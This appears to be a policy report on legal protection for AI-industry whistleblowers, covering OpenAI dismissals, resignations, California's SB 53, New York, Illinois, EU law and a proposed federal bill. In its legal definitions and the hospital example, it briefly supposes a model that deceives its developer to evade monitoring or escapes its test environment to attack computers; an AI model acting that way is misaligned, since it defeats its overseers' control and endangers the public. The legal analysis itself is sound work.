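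OpenAI had reason to worry about insiders. On 13 October, federal agents arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The arrest came after the three researchers had lost their jobs, so it does not explain why OpenAI fired them. Staff had complained for years that secrets were too easy to obtain, and that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Aschenbrenner had also raised concerns about security. A company that tightens its controls in response to such complaints may also become quicker to treat a safety researcher's contact with an outsider as a leak.

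### Those who resigned first

Four people who resigned in 2026 attracted comparable attention. They mostly made arguments, and revealed few facts that their employers had kept secret.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February and explained why in a guest essay in The New York Times. She objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she said held an "archive of human candor" because people confide their medical fears and relationship troubles to it. She argued that advertising would create an incentive to manipulate users. The possibility of advertising was already public. She was predicting the effect of incentives, and wrote only that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be underway". OpenAI did not respond when Scripps News asked for comment.

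Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same week with a letter on X that warned "the world is in peril". He suggested that it had been hard to make sure the company's values governed its actions. At least in the passages Scripps quoted, he did not describe a decision that went against those values, so a reader could not check his claim and a regulator would have had nothing to investigate.

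Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, days after reading METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Some insiders had already said so under their own names. Balesni, for example, posted while still at OpenAI that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone.

Coxon's warning had the largest visible effect. It drew lawmakers' attention, and within days the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced development so that safety work can catch up. He was not solely responsible. Wang had coined the term, according to the fired researchers' letter, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a call for pacing in July. The attack had also given executives a reason to reconsider. But Coxon's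 resignation gave journalists a specific person and date to build their stories around.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in early October, knew more than the others about how the company handled safety. In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the rules by which it assesses dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay quoted by thezvi, he wrote that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could refute this by naming such people. In most of the essay, he argues that AI companies need a stronger safety culture and new science to make sure that models behave well when nobody is watching.

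Achiam publicly responded that the core of Robinson's critique was "substantial and correct". Robinson had less to fear from such an exchange than an employee would, since OpenAI could no longer fire him, but he also couldn't see what the company did next.

Employees who resign before speaking out avoid most of the disputes over motive that follow a dismissal. They are still bound by their confidentiality agreements, which may be one reason these four published more opinions than facts.

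### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Employers almost never admit that they fired someone for making a report, so outsiders have to infer the motive, and the usual clues are unreliable.

The timing of a dismissal is poor evidence of retaliation when raising concerns is part of the employee's job. A safety researcher who objects to something every month will always have objected within a month of her dismissal, whatever the reason for it. If she sends an evaluator a document, she may be both warning about a danger and breaking a confidentiality rule. The employer usually holds the investigation file and has privacy and legal reasons not to publish it, so it may issue the same short statement whether or not it is being honest.

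Motives can also be mixed. A manager who learns of a real but minor breach may fire the employee responsible because she has been troublesome, when he would have given a quieter colleague a warning.

Under the ordinary rules in many employment cases, the employee has to overcome these problems herself. She presents some evidence of retaliation, the employer offers a legitimate reason, and she must then prove that this reason was a pretext. Under the California rule described earlier, she only has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This burden shifting means that the employer, rather than the employee, loses if the evidence on that point is unclear.

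Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have fired the employee even if she had stayed silent. If she had to prove that it would not have, she would lose, because that is only 40 percent likely. If the company instead has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her anyway, she wins. That standard means highly probable, and although courts don't fix a number, 60 percent would not be enough.

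In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, a sales representative said his manager had told him to tint unpopular paint the wrong colour so that the company would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this to an ethics hotline, and the company later fired him, citing poor sales. A federal court ruled against him because he could not prove that this reason was a pretext. In 2022 the California Supreme Court held that the state's whistleblower law did not require him to prove that.

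### The October dismissals under California's rule

Burden shifting applies only in a legal proceeding, and only to someone who has made a protected disclosure. OpenAI has lost some trust by refusing to explain itself in public, but that refusal has no legal effect on its own.

The researchers would first have trouble identifying a protected report. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would probably not count under California's general whistleblower law, because neither is a government agency or a person inside the company with authority to address the problem. If OpenAI fired Korbak purely for how he talked to METR, he might have no claim under that law, even if the firing was unfair.

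Balesni's and Korbak's internal reports went to more suitable recipients. Balesni took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak complained inside the company that METR would get too little access. They would still need to have reasonably suspected a breach of law, and a model with less readable reasoning did not obviously break one. Korbak could argue that limiting METR's access would hide evidence about an illegal intrusion. OpenAI would answer that it had disclosed the attack and invited METR in. SB 53, California's AI law, might help because it does not always require a breach of law.

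If a court accepted one of these reports as protected, the researchers could argue that it contributed to the dismissal by pointing to the short time between the two and to the reasons they say managers gave them. Two of the three reasons concerned contact with the outside safety community whose proposals they were promoting inside the company. OpenAI would reply that it started the investigation because of a news story, questioned other people too, and had long tolerated the researchers' criticism. Korbak had posted that he was happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. The company could add that many other employees had signed the July call for pacing and kept their jobs.

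If the researchers got past that point, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has withheld, showing which policy each of them broke, what information was involved, and how it had treated other employees who did the same. Proof that one of them had sent Greenblatt details of an unreleased design would be a strong defence, and might also end that person's case under the trade-secret exemption in the general law. If OpenAI could show little beyond an unapproved app and disappearing messages, the researchers could ask how many colleagues had used Signal for work without losing their jobs.

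OpenAI could win against one researcher and lose against another, because the facts of each case differ. Wang's case would depend on her use of the mailbox, and Signal might hardly matter to it. Some of the best evidence in Korbak's and Balesni's cases may no longer exist, because the messages deleted themselves. Under the ordinary rules, the researchers would have to prove their case without those messages. Once the burden of proof had shifted to OpenAI, the missing messages would hurt the company instead, although a judge might hesitate to let employees benefit from the loss of messages they had set to disappear.

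## What do the laws now in force protect?

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, which the state's general whistleblower law does not. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. New York's general employment law protects more people and more kinds of warning. Illinois has a similar general law and will add AI-specific terms on 1 January 2027. The European Union has extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act.

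### How California arrived at SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill contained whistleblower protections and would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The technology industry lobbied heavily over it, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues.

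Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The version the California Legislature published in March covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener later added requirements to publish safety information. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the final bill followed the experts' preference for standard disclosures over detailed controls on how companies build models.

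Legislators then narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the main changes:

- They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They excluded models trained with less than a set amount of computing power.
- They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will make annual recommendations to the Legislature instead.
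- They tightened several definitions and added exemptions.

California's enacted law protects employees who report a danger that is both "specific and substantial" and the result of a catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill protected reports that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk", according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

### Who is a covered employee

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large and have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Companies rarely publish their computing figures, so the true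 number was probably higher, and it has probably grown since.

The law's new protection for warnings about danger is limited to covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
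- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

It is unclear how many people this covers. A security engineer who keeps intruders away from model weights is arguably addressing the first kind of incident, so much of a company's technical staff might qualify. A court could instead limit the term to the few people who work specifically on catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to decide. The engineer in the earlier example who notices a training run missing from the board's log might not be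 covered, because her job is to maintain records.

The institute sees one advantage in limiting protection by job, which is that the people covered are likely to understand the risks best. But SB 53 already requires a covered employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, and that requirement would exclude careless claims from any employee. Adding a limit by job mainly excludes people who come across a danger outside their own duties.

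The law does not cover contractors unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. This is a large gap, because frontier developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law also leaves out consultants and external auditors, according to Luskin (2025) in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. It does not mention former employees either, so it is uncertain whether it would help someone whose old employer punished her for a report she made after leaving.

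### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. The first is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The second is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Either must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

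- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property loss.

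Most of the act doesn't apply to smaller models, but the whistleblower chapter uses the broader term "foundation model". A covered employee of a frontier developer can therefore also report a catastrophic risk from one of the developer's smaller models.

A warning can fall outside the definition because of the type of incident it describes. In the water-treatment example, the model gives instructions to a person who then disables a city's controls. The engineer's warning would probably not qualify, even if thousands of people could be harmed. Because a person directs the attack, it is not a crime that the model commits without supervision, and the instructions are not for one of the listed weapons. The same restriction is likely to affect reports of a power grab, since people direct those too.

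The Institute for Law & AI also criticises the single-incident rule because the risk might not count if a model were likely to kill hundreds of people in separate events over several months. The institute calls the 50-casualty threshold unprecedented among state laws that protect people who warn of danger.

An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a foreseeable and material risk exists, and can be wrong about it. Luskin overstates this burden when she argues that whistleblowers would have to show that such a risk exists, which she considers a departure from the usual good-faith standard. The employee still has to estimate casualties from an event that has never happened, and the employer's lawyers will question the estimate afterwards, so someone who isn't sure whether she is warning about 40 casualties or 60 has a good reason to say nothing.

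### Reports that a developer has broken the rules

Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, and these reports need not involve 50 casualties. Other employees can do so under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves. Protection for reporting violations may turn out to be the more useful kind, because SB 53 outlawed a good deal of conduct that had been unwise but legal.

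A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from models that only staff use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

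Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. If that policy is part of a large developer's published framework, ignoring it now breaks state law, because the developer must comply with the framework. An engineer in the company's marketing department could report the violation to a state agency and be protected.

This protection depends heavily on what the company chose to put in its framework. If the framework promises that staff will monitor every test of a model's hacking ability, an employee has something definite to report when a test goes unmonitored. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" gives her much less to report. Developers can also revise their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

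### Where reports can go, and what contracts may not forbid

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. California's is the far more natural reading, because the same act directs the Attorney General to send the state Legislature an annual report on these disclosures. The phrase "federal authority" is a more serious problem. The act does not define it, and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress.

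The Office of Emergency Services is also missing from the list, even though companies must send it their incident reports. An employee can report a violation of law to the office under section 1102.5, but a warning about danger alone is protected only if it goes to a recipient on the list. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so an employee who warns the public is unprotected even if the danger is imminent.

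An agency that receives a warning may be able to do little about it. The institute points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General can pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering trade secrets and security.

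Frontier developers cannot adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. They also cannot sign a contract that stops the employee from making a report protected under section 1102.5. OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms, which had no exception for reports to authorities, would have been hard to defend under this rule. A developer can still ask employees not to criticise it in public, because SB 53 does not protect public criticism.

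Unlike section 1102.5, SB 53 contains no exemption for trade secrets, so a covered employee who sends secret test results to the Attorney General appears to keep her protection from dismissal. Her protection from a trade-secret lawsuit is less certain, because the federal immunity described earlier applies to reports of suspected lawbreaking. If she reported only a danger, she would probably have to argue that the lawsuit itself was retaliation.

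Under Section 5 of SB 53, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could therefore override an employee's rights under the state law.

### The anonymous channel

Every large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a danger of the kind described above or that the company has violated the act. The developer must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response.

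The company must also share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but this requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing. The company does not have to set up a separate route for complaints about officers or directors, and the act does not explicitly prevent the accused person from learning about the report in another way.

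Monthly updates improve on OpenAI's published policy, which sets no deadline for reviewing safety concerns. But they would do little for the water-treatment engineer, whose company plans to release the model in a week, because the first update could arrive three weeks after the release.

The Institute for Law & AI found three weaknesses in the process. The act does not say what makes a channel "reasonable", so a company could put its own lawyers in charge. It does not forbid the company from trying to identify the person who reported, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. And an employee can use the channel if she reports in good faith, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. If she makes an honest report on thin evidence and the company identifies and fires her, she may have no claim under the act.

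All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, for example by displaying a notice at work or by sending a written notice each year and having employees acknowledge it.

### What an employee can win in court

SB 53 has the same burden-shifting rule as California's general whistleblower law. A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer violated the act, and must consider whether the developer's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. If a court ordered a dismissed researcher back to work, she could keep her job, and probably her vesting schedule, for the years a lawsuit might take. The developer could still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

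The financial remedies are less clear. An employee who wins a case may recover legal fees, but the act does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, which Luskin describes as typical in whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the Labor Code's general remedies apply, including a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002 percent of that revenue. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

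Luskin notes that employers can also require arbitration, which they cannot do under Sarbanes-Oxley. If developers send these disputes to private arbitrators, courts may have few chances to decide what "covered employee" means.

The October dismissals show how these rules might apply. Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked on safety and alignment, so they have a good argument that they were covered employees. Balesni could argue that hiding a model's reasoning makes the model more likely to evade control. OpenAI would answer that a general worry about a type of design is not a specific danger.

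### New York

New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, covers much more. It protects employees in every industry who report something they reasonably believe breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). The law sets no minimum number of casualties, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough.

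The protection also covers former employees and individual independent contractors. It applies even when reporting is part of a person's job, which is important for safety researchers, who are paid to raise concerns. It also covers employees who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it. Employees can report to a supervisor or a public body, a category that expressly includes Congress, courts, regulators and the police.

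There is one significant condition. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. She can skip this step in any of these situations:

- The danger to public health or safety is imminent and serious.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment.
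- The practice could endanger a child's welfare.
- She reasonably believes that someone would suffer physical harm.
- She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

The last exception would fit the OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring, if they had worked in New York. After the executives answered that testing must keep to the schedule, the employees would have had strong reason to believe that asking again was pointless.

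An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can have a jury trial. The court can order the employer to reinstate her, pay lost wages and legal costs, and pay punitive damages if the violation was wilful or malicious. But the law lacks California's explicit rule on clear and convincing evidence. The employer has a defence if it acted for reasons other than the report, and the court can order an employee who brings a baseless case to pay the employer's legal fees.

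New York's new AI law adds no whistleblower protections. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires safety frameworks and incident reports much like California's, and leaves rights under other laws intact. The Senate's page for the codified version (2026) lists ten sections, none on employees. An earlier version would have protected whistleblowers by letting employees seek temporary court orders and requiring employers to post notices of their rights, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

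The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The loss of the employee section matters less than it would in another state, because section 740 already protects warnings about danger. The act still helps employees indirectly, because from January 2027 a large developer that ignores its own framework will be breaking New York law, and anyone covered by section 740 can report that without having to show any danger.

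### Illinois

Illinois has AI-specific whistleblower terms. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, with the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's wording, including the definition of a covered employee, the 50-casualty threshold, the anonymous channel and the monthly updates. It also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency.

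The section leaves out California's rules on burden shifting, legal fees and temporary court orders, and the act creates no right for private individuals to sue over violations. An employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 also amended.

Illinois's general whistleblower law is the better protection in most cases. Since 2025 it has covered employees who disclose a practice to a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member, if they believe in good faith that the practice breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues presented New York as the exception to other states' requirement of a breach of law, but Illinois is now an exception too. Its good-faith test is also slightly easier for an employee to meet than New York's reasonable-belief test.

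The Illinois law could protect disclosures that California's does not. SB 315 added a clause that forbids retaliation for disclosing in good faith "any violation" of the AI act, without restricting who may receive the disclosure. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a newspaper. Courts might read it more narrowly, since the neighbouring clauses all concern particular recipients or laws.

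The general law also covers disclosure to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor informs the employer. An employee who took a safety concern to an outside evaluator hired by her company might therefore be protected.

SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but refers to reports "made under Section 30", which has nothing to do with whistleblowers. The whistleblower terms are in Section 20. Unless legislators correct the reference or a court reads it as meaning Section 20, a company could argue that it is entitled to a copy of an employee's report.

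The duty to publish and comply with a safety framework does not begin until 1 January 2028, so during the act's first year an Illinois employee cannot report a breach of the framework as a violation of the act.

### The European Union

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act (2024) extends the directive to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026, the act's general start date. Before then, someone who reported an AI company might have had protection only if the report also concerned a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

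The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can submit information anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them updates and questions through the same encrypted system. For the tool's first eight months, the EU Whistleblower Directive did not yet protect people for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

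The directive uses a broad illegality standard. It covers reasonable suspicions of breaches that have occurred or are very likely to occur, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and board members, as well as a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI considers SB 53's lack of protection for relatives a weakness, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

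A person can report directly to an authority without telling her employer first. She can go public under the conditions that OpenAI listed in its appendix for EU staff. If she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds for its actions. This protects employees more than California's rule, under which the employee must first show that her report contributed to the punishment.

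These rights depend on national laws, which differ. Some countries list the EU legislation that their whistleblower laws cover, and may have to amend the list before employees can confidently rely on those laws. The directive also gives little protection to staff in San Francisco or London, where most frontier research takes place.

### A tester's warning under each law

Suppose a tester who runs cybersecurity evaluations at a large frontier developer finds that a model can get out of its test environment. She believes it could then attack the computers of a regional hospital group, and she expects such an attack to seriously harm about 20 patients and cost $30 million in damage. Nothing has happened yet, and she knows of no rule the company has broken. Her manager tells her to continue, so she writes to a state agency.

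In California she is almost certainly a covered employee. The incident would fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in two ways, as an unsupervised cyberattack and as an escape from control, except that it is too small. If she reports 20 likely casualties, the part of the law that protects warnings about danger does not cover her.

She might still qualify if she described the worst case, because SB 53 concerns the risk of a large disaster, even an unlikely one. If she had good grounds to believe there was a 5 percent chance that the attack would spread to other hospitals and seriously injure 200 people, she could argue that this was a material risk. The act does not define "material", and nobody can know in advance whether a judge would accept 5 percent. A lawyer would therefore advise her to lead with the most alarming estimate she could defend, even though her estimate of what was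 likely would be more useful to the agency.

Otherwise she would need to suspect a violation. If the company's framework promised that testers would contain such models, she could report that the company had not complied with it. She could also cite the Attorney General's November complaint against OpenAI. Both arguments would have been much harder to make before 2026.

New York law would protect her for the warning itself. A foreseeable attack on hospitals is a danger to public safety, and a demonstrated escape makes that danger specific. She has already told her manager, who refused to stop. Her protection would be less certain if the likely target were a statistics website, because a data breach that injures nobody may not endanger public health or safety. In that case she would again need to report a breach of law.

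Illinois's general Whistleblower Act would give her similar protection, but section 20 of the state's new AI act would not, because it sets the same threshold as California's law.

In the EU, the tester would need to connect the danger to a duty in the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of casualties. But the act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the company could argue that its evaluation was exempt. The tester could answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks arising from development. Her case would be stronger if the company already sold an earlier version of the same model in Europe.

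The table shows how her position would change if the facts were different. The Illinois and New York entries include the AI laws that take effect in January 2027.

| What she does or who she is | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns an agency of a danger to about 20 people, with no known breach | Not covered | Covered | Covered by the general law | Covered only if she suspects a breach of EU law |
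| Reports that the company is ignoring its published framework | Covered | Covered | Covered from 2028 | Covered if this also breaches the AI Act |
| Works as an independent contractor | Not covered | Covered | Covered only if the law treats her as an employee | Covered |
| Tells a newspaper | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered for a violation of the AI act | Covered in limited circumstances |
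| Tells an outside evaluator | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered if the evaluator has a contract and informs the company | Not normally covered |
| Refuses to run the test | Covered by the general law only if the test would break the law | Covered | Depends on the general law's rules on illegal acts | Not covered unless she also reports a breach |

The July attack on Hugging Face is close to the tester's example. It is not publicly known to have caused any deaths or injuries. If an OpenAI employee in San Francisco had accurately predicted it in June, her warning would probably have fallen below SB 53's threshold, unless she had also warned of something much worse.

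### Use so far

No official count of reports under SB 53 exists yet. Starting 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymous, combined figures. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them through records requests.

The figures will include covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, but probably not those sent only to a federal authority or made through a company's own channel. The requirement also doesn't cover reports that other staff make under the general whistleblower law. A low number could mean that few employees had concerns, that employees raised their concerns internally, or that they doubted whether the law covered them.

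The other states will publish even less about whistleblowers. New York's first annual report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Both must count safety incidents but need not count reports from employees.

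## What would a federal law add?

California's law would probably not protect the tester in the hospital example for her warning, because she expected about 20 casualties and the law requires more than 50. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect her in any state. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who had questioned OpenAI about its exit contracts, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed neither this bill nor its House companion, H.R. 3460.

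### What employees could report, and to whom

The bill would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. The lapse need not break a law or endanger the public. The bill would cover complaints like those OpenAI staff made about poor protection of company secrets, if the secrets concerned the most advanced systems.

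It also protects reports of an "AI violation". That term includes any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part is close to the danger standard that protects federal employees, but adds national security.

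Unlike the federal employees' rule, the wording defines an AI violation as the employer's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself, and this could cause trouble. An employee who first tells her manager about a problem, before anyone has had a chance to deal with it, might struggle to say what the company has failed to do. A court could read the text generously, since it protects "information regarding" a violation. A cautious lawyer would still tell her to describe the danger in writing, keep the reply, and report again if the reply was inadequate.

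The term "violation" is also slightly misleading, because the bill protects a person who reports that a company ignored a danger but imposes no safety duties on the company.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. An engineer who maintains training records would have the same protection as a safety researcher, and so would a contractor paid to test a model. Whistleblowers need only reasonably believe that what they report is a vulnerability or a violation.

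The U.S. Senate text also defines an employer broadly, as almost anyone engaged in commerce who pays for work, whether or not they develop AI. It excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors and map software, but little else. A nurse whose hospital ignored evidence that its AI software was missing strokes could rely on the same law as an OpenAI engineer. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips suggests in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* that industry groups might want to comment on the bill's scope if it could reach every employer that uses AI tools.

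The bill would protect an employee who reports to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. California's SB 53 may not cover reports to Congress. Inside the company, she could report to a supervisor or to anyone there who she reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or act. The bill would also protect people who testify or help with an official investigation.

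It does not list journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or boards of directors, although a director might count as someone "working for the employer". Whether a director counts could matter for someone like Mikita Balesni, who says he took his proposal to an OpenAI board member.

### Complaints and remedies

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. The bill's rules of proof come from an aviation whistleblower law and include burden shifting much like California's.

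An employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial if the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes this as protection against the long delays common in administrative cases.

The bill leaves the filing deadline unclear. An employee has three years to sue from when she learns the relevant facts, or six years from the retaliation, with an outer limit of ten years. But she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint. The aviation law allows only 90 days. If that limit carries over with the rest of the procedure, an employee who relied on the Center's statement that she has at least three years to file could miss the deadline and lose her claim.

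An employee who won would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If she earned $300,000 a year and spent two years out of work, the doubled back pay alone would come to $1.2 million. SB 53 does not mention back pay.

The bill would prevent any contract, company policy or condition of employment from waiving these rights. This specifically covers agreements that force employees into arbitration or mediation before they can seek relief. SB 53 has no such bar.

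### The tester's case under the bill

The tester's manager told her to continue after she showed him that a model could escape and attack hospitals, so she can point to a failure to respond. The danger is specific. Because the bill requires no minimum number of casualties, she would not have to lead with an unlikely worst case that reaches 50.

The bill might not protect the warning she sent to a state emergency office. It does not limit "regulatory or law enforcement agency" to federal agencies, but the office might be neither regulatory nor law enforcement. A letter to the US Justice Department or a member of Congress would be safer.

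The bill also protects only a "lawful act". If she attached secret test results, the company could argue that she had broken trade-secret law, because the federal immunity for whistleblowers covers reports of a suspected violation of law and she suspected only a danger. She could reply that ignoring such a danger is a "violation" under the bill, but a judge might not apply the bill's definition to the trade-secret statute. She could avoid the dispute by describing the results without handing over the documents.

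The table assumes that she works in San Francisco and compares her present position with her position under the bill.

| What she does or who she is | California now | Under the federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the state Attorney General of a danger to about 20 people, with no known breach | Not covered | Covered if the company has failed to respond appropriately |
| Sends the same warning to a member of Congress | Not covered | Covered on the same condition |
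| Reports that the company is ignoring its published framework | Covered | Covered only if this also breaks federal law or leaves a specific danger unaddressed |
| Works as an independent contractor | Not covered | Covered |
| Has already left the company | Uncertain | Covered |
| Tells a newspaper or an outside evaluator | Not covered | Not covered |
| Refuses to run the test | Covered only if the test would break the law | Not covered unless she also makes a report |

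The engineer in the water-treatment example would gain as much. SB 53 would probably not cover her, because a person rather than a model would carry out the attack. The federal definition includes dangers from the "use" of AI. Her manager marked the finding as low priority and kept the release date, which is evidence of a failure to respond.

The bill would change less in New York, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects such warnings. The federal bill would add double back pay, the rule that the employer needs clear and convincing evidence, and the freedom to go to an agency without first giving the employer a chance to fix the problem.

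### Gaps that supporters want to close

In July 2026, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), which both want the bill to pass, compared it with best practice and concluded that it already performs well but should be stronger (*AWPA Suggested Amendments*, 2026). The following month, Sayidali and colleagues, who include AIWI's founder and two people affiliated with CARMA, identified three gaps in the bill.

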